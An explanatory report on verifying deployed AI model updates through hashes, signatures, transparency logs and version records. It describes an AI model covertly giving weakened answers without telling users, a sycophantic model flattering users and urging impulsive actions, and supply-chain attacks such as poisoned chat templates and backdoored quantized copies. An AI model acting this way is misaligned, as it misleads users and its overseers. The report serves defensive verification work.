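# Provenance records for updates to deployed AI models: what a buyer can verify without adversarial testing

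## Deployed models, their updates and what a buyer can check

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the developer's organization can use, either by downloading it or by sending requests to a service that runs it. Developers keep changing these models after release, often under the same name. Provenance records are the documents and cryptographic values that connect a model to its publisher, its earlier versions and how its developer made it. These records let a consumer check some claims about the model without adversarial testing, which is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A consumer here is anyone who relies on a model they did not train, whether a company, a public body, a developer, or an auditor acting for one of these.

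OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, shows what happens when such records are missing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI intervened by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

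Within six days, the label "GPT-4o" had covered at least three different systems (the old version, the new one, and the new one with a patched prompt). During the rollout and the rollback, two people could have had different versions at the same moment. An entry of 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", but OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and that its notes contained too little information. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that users could not tell which version they were talking to, and that results researchers had obtained only a few days before might no longer hold. However, Neowin (2025) reported at the time that the update had reached only ChatGPT and not yet the API, the interface through which developers' own programs send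 requests to a model. Researchers who had tested through the API were therefore probably unaffected, though they had only OpenAI's word for it.

### What can change under one name

A hosted model's answers come from a served configuration, which includes the weights (the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up the model), the system prompt, the filters that screen requests and responses, the sampling settings that control how the system picks each next word, and the underlying software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis also include the retrieval components that fetch documents for the model, the tools it can call, and the routing that sends a request to one machine or another. A provider can change any of these separately.

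Some updates produce a new checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. The GPT-4o update did this, and it was not unusual, since OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in under a year, each involving new training on top of a base model. In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Fine-tuning is a smaller operation that trains an existing checkpoint further on a narrower set of data. Quantization uses no new data, but it can change nearly every number in the file because it stores the weights at lower precision to reduce the cost of running the model.

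An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed. Anyone using an adapter depends on both the adapter file and the base model file, which may come from different publishers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists the link between adapter and base among the dependencies that no current tool tracks or enforces, so a new base can change how an adapter works even when the adapter itself is unchanged.

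Other updates do not change the weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a shorter default reasoning time, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. These changes did not affect customers who used the same models through the API.

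Filters can also change which model answers a request. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. When Fable's filters flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, so answers under the Fable name could come from two sets of weights. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates an update of the biology filter to 6 August 2026 on the company's own platforms, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's hosting services "to follow". For a time, the answer to a biology question could therefore depend on where the customer had bought access.

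Users saw a notice when Opus answered instead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, for requests about cutting-edge AI development, Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and put the share of affected traffic at roughly 0.03%. After protests, it made the restriction visible.

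Buyers may need to re-evaluate a model even after a fix. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 25 September 2026 records a fix to how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled image inputs, and recommends that customers who use images rerun their evaluations.

### Which system a claim is about

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability and define it in terms of resolutions and contexts. A *resolution* r maps an identifier i, such as a model name, to a system configuration. A *context* C is the set of circumstances in which people rely on the identifier: a time window, a jurisdiction, a population of users, or some combination. The resolution is stable for i over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. Stability fails if the identifier leads to materially different configurations. By this test, "GPT-4o" was unstable for ChatGPT users over the last week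 of April 2025, though it may well have been stable over a single afternoon the week before.

The definition matters because of what it does to safety claims. On their analysis, the statement that a system has some property P contains two assertions:

1. Someone evaluated some configuration, and that configuration had P.
2. The system that people now reach through the identifier, in the context where they rely on the claim, is that configuration.

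The first is about substance and the second about reference, and either can be false while the other is true. A researcher who queries the same model name and cannot reproduce a published result cannot tell whether the result was wrong, the methods differed, or the provider changed the system in between. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim *bound* when the identifier's resolution is stable and the identifier leads to something. The latter condition matters in practice because providers retire models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can now recheck earlier findings about it there.

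Providers have to decide what "materially" covers, and they have misjudged it before. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle. Anthropic tested its instruction about short answers for several weeks and saw no regression, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two different models. If a provider records only the changes it considers important, it may leave out the ones that consumers most need to know about.

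### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A stable reference needs an identifier that always refers to the same content. The simplest is a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from a file. In practice, files with different contents never share one. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" is 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A model file of several hundred gigabytes works the same way, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Programmers already rely on hashes in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of source code. Git identifies each saved state by a hash of its content, so the identifier can't be moved to a different state the way a release label can.

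Different hashes show that two files differ but not by how much, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a harmless change of file format from a complete retraining. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that a matching hash also gives no evidence that a checkpoint came from the training procedure its documents describe.

A hash is also only as trustworthy as the place where the consumer found it, since an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures deal with this by having the publisher hold a private key and publish the matching public key. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes how the consumer checks a signature by using the public key to recover the hash that the publisher signed, then comparing it with a fresh hash of the file received.

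An example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, one of the standard schemes. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The consumer raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. If the file on the consumer's disk also hashes to 4, the signature is valid. Anyone could work out the private key from a public key this small. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the private key at that size.

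According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, signatures are used to detect unauthorized modifications, authenticate the signer, and give the recipient evidence to show a third party. A buyer could use that evidence in a dispute. But a signature does not show that the signed content is true, since a publisher can sign a false description of its training data.

ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported in December that unreleased models had found flaws in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will keep their methods unpublished and switch systems by mid-2027. Signatures often rely on the same hard problems as encryption. A record meant to last for years should therefore state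 which signature scheme it uses, so that the publisher can sign it again under another.

A Merkle tree extends hashing from one item to many. With four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, a developer hashes each to get a, b, c and d, then hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. Hashing ab and cd together gives a single value, the root. By publishing the root alone, the developer commits to all four checkpoints. To prove later that C was among them, the developer hands over C, d and ab. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with d and then with ab, and checks whether the final hash matches the published root, without needing A, B or D. Even with a million items, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying the training of research models, uses this method to save space. The scientist commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through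 the training data with a single root and keeps only the stretches that a checker later selects.

### Five claims, and the records that bear on them

A seller who calls a model "the audited version, trained on licensed data and safe for customer service" is making several claims, and no single record supports them all. It helps to ask separately which model this is, how it was updated from earlier versions, how its developer trained it, what property it provably has, and how it behaves.

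| Claim | Records that bear on it | How a consumer checks | Adversarial tests needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model this is | Hash and signature of the weights; for a hosted model, remote attestation (a hardware-signed report of the software, and possibly the weights, that a protected part of the processor has loaded) | Recompute the hash and verify the signature or report | No |
| How it got here | Version transition records (signed statements linking an old version to a new one, with what changed, how and on whose authority); a transparency log (a public record that accepts new entries and exposes any removal or alteration) | Follow the links back and check each entry against the log | No |
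| How its developer trained it | Training provenance (the record of data, code, base model and procedure); logs of intermediate checkpoints | Verify who signed the record; rerun parts of the training and compare | No |
| What property it provably has | A structural certificate (a checkable proof that the property follows from the model's construction or weights, under stated premises) | Run the proof checker and examine the premises | No, for the stated property |
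| How it behaves | Benchmark scores, reports of adversarial tests, experience in use | Run tests or study other people's | Yes, where the claim covers deliberate misuse or rare failures |

A valid signature falls furthest short of proving the claim in the training row, because it shows only who vouches for the record. Checking the training means repeating some of it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick behavioural fingerprints with occasional demands that the trainer replay part of the run. They tested this on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

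A buyer can rarely use a good answer in one row to answer the next. If OpenAI had published complete records for the first three rows in April 2025, users could have dated the change to the day, tied their complaints to a version, and read that thumbs-up ratings now counted as a reward. They could not have learned from those records that the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's own behavioural tests had not shown it either. The evaluations before launch generally looked good, and a small trial group liked the model. The main warning came from a few expert testers who thought that it "felt" slightly off.

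### What the consumer's access allows

The number of these checks a consumer can carry out depends on what they have access to. A consumer who holds the weights is best able to check the model's identity, because they can hash the file, verify the signature and run a certificate's proof checker on their own machine. They also choose the prompt, filters and software, so nobody else can change the served configuration without their knowledge. They know no more about the model's training than the publisher has recorded.

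A buyer with only API access has no file to hash and sees only outputs, whatever metadata the provider attaches, and public documentation. To identify the model, the buyer has to rely on the provider's word, on hardware attestation where the provider offers it, or on statistical comparison of answers over time. Dated version names are weaker evidence than they look, since Ristea and Mavroudis found that the configuration fingerprints OpenAI returned for such names kept changing. Customers of a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can download and verify the published weights, but still not know whether the host is running those weights, a quantized copy, or a version with the guardrails removed.

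An auditor with privileged access may see the weights, training records and internal logs, often before release. The auditor can then determine whether the tested configuration had the property in question, but not whether the public later receives the same configuration. Regulators already faced this problem when authorities in Europe and the United States took action after reports in late December 2025 that Grok, xAI's model, could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. They argue that if nobody can match the running system to the audited one, auditors must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

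## Checking that a model file is the one its publisher signed

A downloadable model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, a tokenizer that turns text into the numbers the model takes as input, and often a template that wraps each user message in a standard format. Signing such a folder is more awkward than signing one program. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the publisher signs each file separately, people can mix signed files from different releases and every signature will still be valid. If the publisher instead signs a single archive of all the files, it has to re-sign and redistribute the whole archive after even a one-line change to the configuration.

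OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format designed to avoid both problems. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with others in the Open Source Security Foundation, which works on the security of open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers a list of files. To produce it, the publisher's signing program does the following:

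1. It hashes every file in the folder, typically with SHA-256.
2. It writes the file paths and hashes into a list called the manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that a change to any listed file will show.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check it (a public key, a certificate or a log entry) into one small file, the bundle. The model files themselves stay as they were.

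The manifest has a separate hash for each file, so a computer can hash several files at once, and a consumer who needs only some files can check just those.

### What the consumer checks

The consumer must first decide whose signature to accept, a choice that software cannot make for them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), puts this step before any cryptography. The consumer then checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file on disk, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches.

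Red Hat demonstrates this check on Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. The tool's verification command succeeds on the signed folder. Deleting the configuration file makes the same command fail with "Signature mismatch", although the weights are unchanged.

When the publisher has used Sigstore, a free signing service, the consumer has to enter the signer's expected identity (such as an e-mail address) and the login provider that vouches for it in the verification command. The provider matters because a different one might give the same address to somebody else. The consumer should get both from somewhere other than the download page, such as a contract or the publisher's own website. If the consumer copies the identity from the signature bundle instead, the check shows only that the signer named there signed the file, not that this signer is the publisher.

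A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or identity signed a particular manifest, and that the files on the consumer's disk matched that manifest at the time of the check. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, or that its developer trained it as the documentation describes. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness, or robustness.

A signature also can't reveal anything that happened before signing. An insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and the publisher would unknowingly sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model when training ends and again at publication.

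### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS supports several signing methods, which differ mainly in what the consumer has to know beforehand and in how much damage a thief can do.

| Signing method | What the consumer needs beforehand | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The publisher's public key | Sign anything with a stolen key until consumers stop accepting it |
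| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | Sign with a stolen key until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
| Sigstore | The publisher's identity and login provider | Sign through a hijacked account, leaving an entry in a public log |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the last method works. The person or automated process that signs the model logs in with an identity provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that login, which lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, and the publisher ships proof of the log entry with the model. With that proof, consumers can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

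With this method, the publisher has no long-lived key to guard, and a rogue employee can't sign a model in the company's name without leaving a record in the public log. But somebody has to look for that record, and the documentation of the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, tells publishers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity. It describes Sigstore's own monitoring program as still in development. Sigstore is also a poor fit for networks cut off from the internet, where operators generally use keys or certificates instead.

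### Who signs models today

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, a download site, since March 2025. Another NVIDIA document says only that the company has "started signing" models there and aims eventually to sign them all. A buyer should therefore check that the particular model has a signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* warns that the automatic checksum test in the company's deployment software is separate from the signature check, which the customer has to run.

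HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping signatures. Model pages on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, may give checksums for the models' files, but *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) notes that users cannot verify with certainty that such information is true.

Even when a model is signed, few consumers check the signature automatically. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that signature checks were still enforced manually when a server downloads a model. He has proposed building enforcement into KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, and the project's developers were reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

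### How long the check takes

Checking the signature itself takes a fraction of a second. Nearly all the time goes on hashing, which requires reading every byte of the model. Dhekne (2026) measured a hashing speed of about 310 MiB (325 million bytes) per second in *Modelstamp*, a tool that checks saved models before loading them. At that speed, hashing a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each (140 GB), takes just over seven minutes.

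That figure is extrapolated from Dhekne's tests, in which the largest file was 1 GiB, and it is probably optimistic for a single pass on a modest machine. Dhekne read each file into memory before timing the hash, but a 140 GB model would have to be read from disk. When Kliukovkin hashed a 140 GB file after downloading it, the extra pass took about 20 minutes on a disk limited to 125 MiB per second and made delivery 53% slower. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, because the processor could hash faster than the data came in. Splitting the weights into files that can be hashed in parallel also helps. Seven files of 20 GB each would take about a minute at Dhekne's speed if the disk could supply about 2.3 GB per second.

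For a buyer who checks a model once on arrival, an ordinary processor is fast enough. Hashing on a GPU, the chip that runs the model, makes the most sense for operators who want to check the weights every time they load them. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory could change the weights after the main processor checks them and before the model runs. They propose hashing on the GPU itself and publish their code, but their results section gives no timings.

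Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, loads the weights into GPU memory, splits them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version was 11 to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, depending on the model and the hash function. The highest figure was for SHA3. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, Sentry was at most 30 times faster on the main test GPU.

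These results don't transfer directly to the 140 GB example. The largest model in the tests had 1.6 billion parameters, and the main test GPU had 48 GB of memory, so an operator would have to spread a 70-billion-parameter model over several GPUs or check it in pieces. The root of a Merkle tree also differs from a file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so consumers can use Sentry only if the publisher has signed a hash computed the same way.

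### Failures that the check catches or misses

An altered file produces a mismatch, as in Red Hat's demonstration, but only if there is a signature to compare it with. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature bundle, and a server that only logs a warning will then run the attacker's file. Kliukovkin argues that a server should instead refuse to start a model whenever the signature is missing or the checking program crashes.

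**Unsigned tokenizer, template or configuration.** If the manifest lists only the weights, verification succeeds whatever the other files contain. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the template and leaves the signed weights alone. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper found this practice rare on open model sites, where people treat templates as code they can edit. A buyer can find unsigned files by comparing the files in the folder with those listed in the manifest.

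Anyone can modify a well-known model and sign the copy under their own name, and the signature will be valid. The check will reject the copy only if the consumer has specified whose signature to expect. Specifying the signer may not be enough when a publisher has many models, since an attacker could substitute a different model signed by the same publisher. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore also compares the model's name and, where available, its version.

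If someone signs a model with the publisher's stolen key, the consumer sees a normal success message. With a long-lived key, the publisher may discover the theft only when it notices a model it never released. Sigstore's log lets the publisher discover it earlier, if it monitors the log. Dhekne tested a weaker arrangement, in which the producer and the consumer share one secret key. Anyone who can check a file can then also forge one without stealing a key. As expected, Modelstamp accepted such a forgery.

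Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, often made by a third party. Its hash differs from the original's, so a check against the original signature fails, just as it would after tampering. The person who made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that this signature shows only who released the copy. Someone who had inserted a backdoor could sign the copy too.

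To check that a quantized copy was made from the original model, a buyer has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the file.

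They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. They matched one using only the published information, and seven on standard PC processors after supplying two missing details, the precision used for each group of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding. On some machines, the setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds, which is enough to change the stored weights. The effect on quality was negligible in the one model they checked, so two legitimate copies can have different hashes and work equally well. Until publishers record these details, the safer choices are a quantized version signed by the original developer or one that the consumer makes from verified weights.

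**Changes to the surrounding software.** A model can behave differently after an upgrade to the libraries that run it, and the signature will still be valid because no file in the folder has changed. Modelstamp addresses part of this problem by recording the versions of relevant packages when someone saves the model and comparing them before loading. In 14 tests, it reported the relevant changes, such as an upgrade of the scikit-learn library from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and ignored upgrades to unrelated packages. But it tracks only nine packages, mostly for conventional statistical models. It doesn't track GPU drivers or PyTorch, which many language models run on. If it reports a difference, the consumer may want to test the model again, though the model's answers may not have changed.

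An attacker who controls the download site can replace the current release with an earlier one that has a known flaw. The signature check still succeeds because the publisher did sign the earlier release. Modelstamp accepted an old signed file for this reason. A buyer who knows which version to expect can require its exact hash, but one who wants the latest release needs a trustworthy record of which version is the latest, which a signature on a single release can't provide.

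## Checking the update history

A buyer who wants to know which release is the latest, or what changed since the last one, needs version transition records, which are signed statements that link each version of a model to the one before. These records have no settled format, but several proposals overlap enough to suggest what a useful one would contain. The example below, with shortened hashes, is for a customer-service model called Tern, sold by an imaginary company, Larkfield.

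| Field | Record 7 |
|---|---|
| Previous record | 91c4… (hash of record 6) |
| Parent | Tern 2.3, manifest a07e… |
| Child | Tern 2.4, manifest 5d1b… |
| Kind of change | Fine-tuning on recent support conversations |
| Training record | c3f8… |
| Test record | 77a2… |
| Release rule | No test score more than 1 point below Tern 2.3 |
| Approver | Larkfield's head of model releases |
| Rollout | 3 March 2026, 09:00 to 4 March 2026, 17:00 UTC |
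| Earlier evidence that still holds | Licence review of the base model's training data |
| Earlier evidence to redo | All tests of how the model answers |
| Signature | Larkfield's release key |

The record identifies the parent and child models by hashes of their manifests, so the hashes cover the tokenizer, template and configuration as well as the weights. For a hosted model, the manifest should also list the system prompt and filters. None of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026 would have altered a hash of the weights.

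The training and test entries are hashes too. Larkfield can keep its test report confidential, but it can't later swap in a more favorable one, because the replacement would have a different hash. The record includes the release rule because, as Cesarano and Monperrus argue, a developer who changes a threshold can change which candidate reaches customers without changing the training.

The rollout has a start and an end because two versions may be in service at once, as with GPT-4o. *Adaptive Domain Models* (Haynes, 2026) proposes a design for small specialized models that keep learning in use. It requires a single version to handle each request from start to finish, and any later calculation that depends on the answer must use the same version or start again.

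Haynes also proposes that version records identify which earlier results still apply after an update and which the developer must establish again, which could save a buyer a lot of work. Fine-tuning Tern did not change the base model's data, so the licence review still applies, but tests of Tern 2.3 are weak evidence about how 2.4 answers. Some mathematical proofs carry over more easily because they cover every model built in a certain way. However, the record of which results still apply reflects Larkfield's own judgement, and providers have misjudged their own updates before.

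### Chaining the records by hash

Suppose Larkfield discloses in record 6 that it removed a safety filter, and later edits the record to read "bug fixes". The edited record has a new hash, 0be2…, but record 7 still contains the old one, 91c4…, so anyone who follows the link finds a mismatch. To hide the edit, Larkfield would have to put the new hash into record 7. That would change record 7's hash, so Larkfield would also have to update record 8, and so on up to the newest record. If Larkfield deletes record 6 instead, record 7 points to a record that no longer exists.

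Deleting the newest record leaves no broken link, so only a customer who has kept that record or its hash will notice. The newest hash is therefore worth saving at every check, because those 32 bytes let the customer detect any later change to the history up to that point.

The links connect records rather than models, because links between model hashes would form a loop when a provider returns to an earlier version. OpenAI, for example, deployed the same GPT-4o weights before and after the faulty update. In a chain of records, that rollback would add a new record with the faulty version as parent, the earlier version as child and "rollback" as the kind of change.

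A more serious weakness is that the provider can rewrite a chain that only it keeps. Because it holds the signing key, it can change record 6, recompute every later hash, sign everything again and publish a new history that passes every check. It can also keep two histories, showing regulators one that records the filter's removal and customers one that omits it. Each would be valid on its own, so regulators and customers would discover the difference only by comparing hashes with each other.

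In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes signing each stage of a model's life, but acknowledges that an attacker with the provider's top-level key could forge the whole chain of signatures. Sharif recommends keeping that key in secure hardware and requiring several people to create it. These measures help protect against thieves, but they don't stop a provider from rewriting its own history.

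### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A transparency log makes such rewriting much harder to hide. The best-known logs record the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the real site, because a certificate authority might issue a false certificate without the site owner's knowledge. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies these public logs and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The specification has only "Experimental" status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, but the approach is already widely used. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, puts the number of logged certificates at more than 10 billion.

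The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, adds new ones only at the end, and signs the root. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, the same way the developer in the earlier example proved that checkpoint C was among the four.

The proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof from a tree of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash. For a billion entries, it needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

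A consistency proof shows that the log still contains everything it contained before, unchanged and in the same order. Say a customer saved the root when the log held three records, A, B and C, and it now holds seven, A to G. Small letters stand for hashes, as before. The old root was the hash of ab and c, and the new one is the hash of abcd and efg. The log sends c, d, ab and efg, and the customer does the following:

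1. Hash ab with c, and check that the result matches the saved root.
2. Hash c with d to get cd, then ab with cd to get abcd.
3. Hash abcd with efg, and check that the result matches the new root.

Both checks use the same ab and c. If the operator had altered, removed or reordered any of the first three records, no values could pass both checks unless the operator had found two different inputs with the same hash. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, according to Laurie and colleagues' formula.

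Neither proof shows whether an entry is honest or expected, so somebody has to read the entries. On the web, monitors regularly fetch all new certificates and look for ones that the site's owner never requested. For a model, the publisher would look for records it never signed, and a customer's auditor would look for changes nobody had mentioned.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator can still keep two trees and show one to some customers and the other to the rest. Consistency proofs won't reveal this as long as no customer sees both trees. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this, conclude that consumers have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedy to other work.

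The usual remedy is a set of witnesses, independent servers that each store the last root they signed for a log and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. According to the technical specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's signature on a root means that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had observed. The customer's software rejects any root without enough of these signatures. It can check them offline, which helps if an attacker controls the customer's network and could block attempts to compare roots with others.

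transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but that ruling out split views takes agreement among several. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and customers insist on 10 signatures. To pass off two conflicting trees, the operator needs 10 signatures on each, so at least five witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If customers insist on only eight, one dishonest witness could be enough. The arithmetic also assumes that customers and monitors rely on the same 15. If they use separate sets, the operator can show each set a different tree.

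The witness network that transparency.dev described had 15 devices, each with a trusted custodian. But one team, TrustFabric, operated the network and staked its reputation on it, so the witnesses were less independent than 15 separately operated ones would be. transparency.dev calls for more independent operators.

Witness signatures take up more room than the proofs. For new deployments, the cosignature specification recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Each signature is 2,420 bytes instead of 64. Ten signatures take up about 24 kilobytes, which is negligible next to a model file.

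### Standards and prototypes for logging model updates

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) project extends these logs from certificates to signed statements about any product. Its main document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), came out in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. A companion document on the interface for submitting statements had reached the final editing queue by July, according to the IETF's *Review request* (2026).

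In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement that names the issuer and the subject, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published admission rules. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The service must register the statement before releasing the receipt, whereas a certificate log can issue a signed timestamp first and supply the inclusion proof later.

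The service can register a statement without interpreting it, so Larkfield could register its record unchanged. To keep the text confidential, Larkfield could register only a hash of the record, though the timing of entries might still reveal when it builds and releases models. The standard requires that everyone with access to the log see the same sequence of statements, but the operator chooses the log design. A buyer should therefore ask what prevents the operator from showing different sequences to different people, and who the witnesses are.

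Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft had already built a prototype, the Code Transparency Service, based on drafts of SCITT. Their example is a hosted chatbot. The model developer registers each new version of the model, the application provider registers each version of its server, and the cloud company registers each version of the software that runs them. Before sending anything private, the customer's program checks a hardware report of the code in use and a receipt for its registration. Apple uses a comparable log for the servers behind its own AI features.

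The design is partly meant to expose an attack that signatures alone can't catch. A provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, signs a malicious version as a security update and sends one customer to it. Its answers look normal, but it copies the customer's conversations to someone else. To obtain a receipt, the provider must register that version publicly, where an auditor may notice it. With ordinary software, the auditor can then inspect the code if somebody has kept it, and the Microsoft group suggests requiring storage outside the software provider's control. An auditor can't judge model weights by reading the numbers, but has good reason to question the provider about a version that only one customer received.

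The prototype registered 1,550 statements per second, or about 134 million a day, so capacity is not the obstacle. A more realistic worry is that an attacker could compromise the service and make it issue false receipts. Anyone with a copy of the log can replay it and expose the false receipts, so it is important that people other than the operator keep copies.

Sharif's proposal has a much weaker status than SCITT. It describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, an optional quantized copy, the deployment and each answer, with every record containing the hash of the one before. The fields are a useful pattern, but the chain covers only a single version of the model. The record for the weights has no entry for the previous version, so the chain on its own would not give a buyer an update history.

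It is also an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. Sharif dated it 31 March 2026, and it expired on 2 October, apparently without a newer revision. The heading "Intended status: Standards Track" expresses the author's aim, not a decision by the IETF. A buyer should not accept a supplier's description of this draft as "the IETF standard" for model records. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Anthonysamy and colleagues, 2026), a June draft by Google employees, is also only a proposal, despite its title. It would give providers a common format for declaring how outsiders can verify their security and privacy controls.

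### Failures that a log exposes or misses

| Failure | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Altered or deleted entry | A consistency proof from a saved root |
| Split view | Enough independent witnesses, or customers comparing roots |
| Old signed version passed off as current | A search for newer records, or a recent proof that there are none |
| Update withheld from a customer | Comparison with the newest record, if the customer has a recent root |
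| Revoked version still in use | A later withdrawal record, if the publisher logged one |
| Change never logged | For a downloaded model, a hash with no matching record; for a hosted model, nothing in the log |

**Rollback.** An inclusion proof for an old version stays valid indefinitely, because its record is still in the log. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest two ways to check that a version is current. The publisher can give each record an expiry date and renew it while the version is still good, or the log can issue fresh receipts proving that no newer record has replaced the old one. If the host fetches such a receipt every day, customers know their version was the latest no more than a day ago. A day's delay is fine for routine updates, but perhaps too long for an urgent security fix. Shorter intervals should be feasible, since the prototype could produce 5,100 receipts per second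 per processor thread.

A hosting company can delay an important fix or never install it, and a log cannot prevent this. An attacker who controls the customer's connection can also present an old root to hide the fix. Witnesses' signatures include times, so the customer can limit this attack by rejecting any root that witnesses last signed more than, say, a day ago.

Nobody can remove a record from the log, so the publisher has to withdraw a faulty version by adding a new record. Birkholz and colleagues recommend registering it under the same issuer and subject names as the original. A consumer should therefore search by subject, because checking only the old record's receipt would not reveal the withdrawal.

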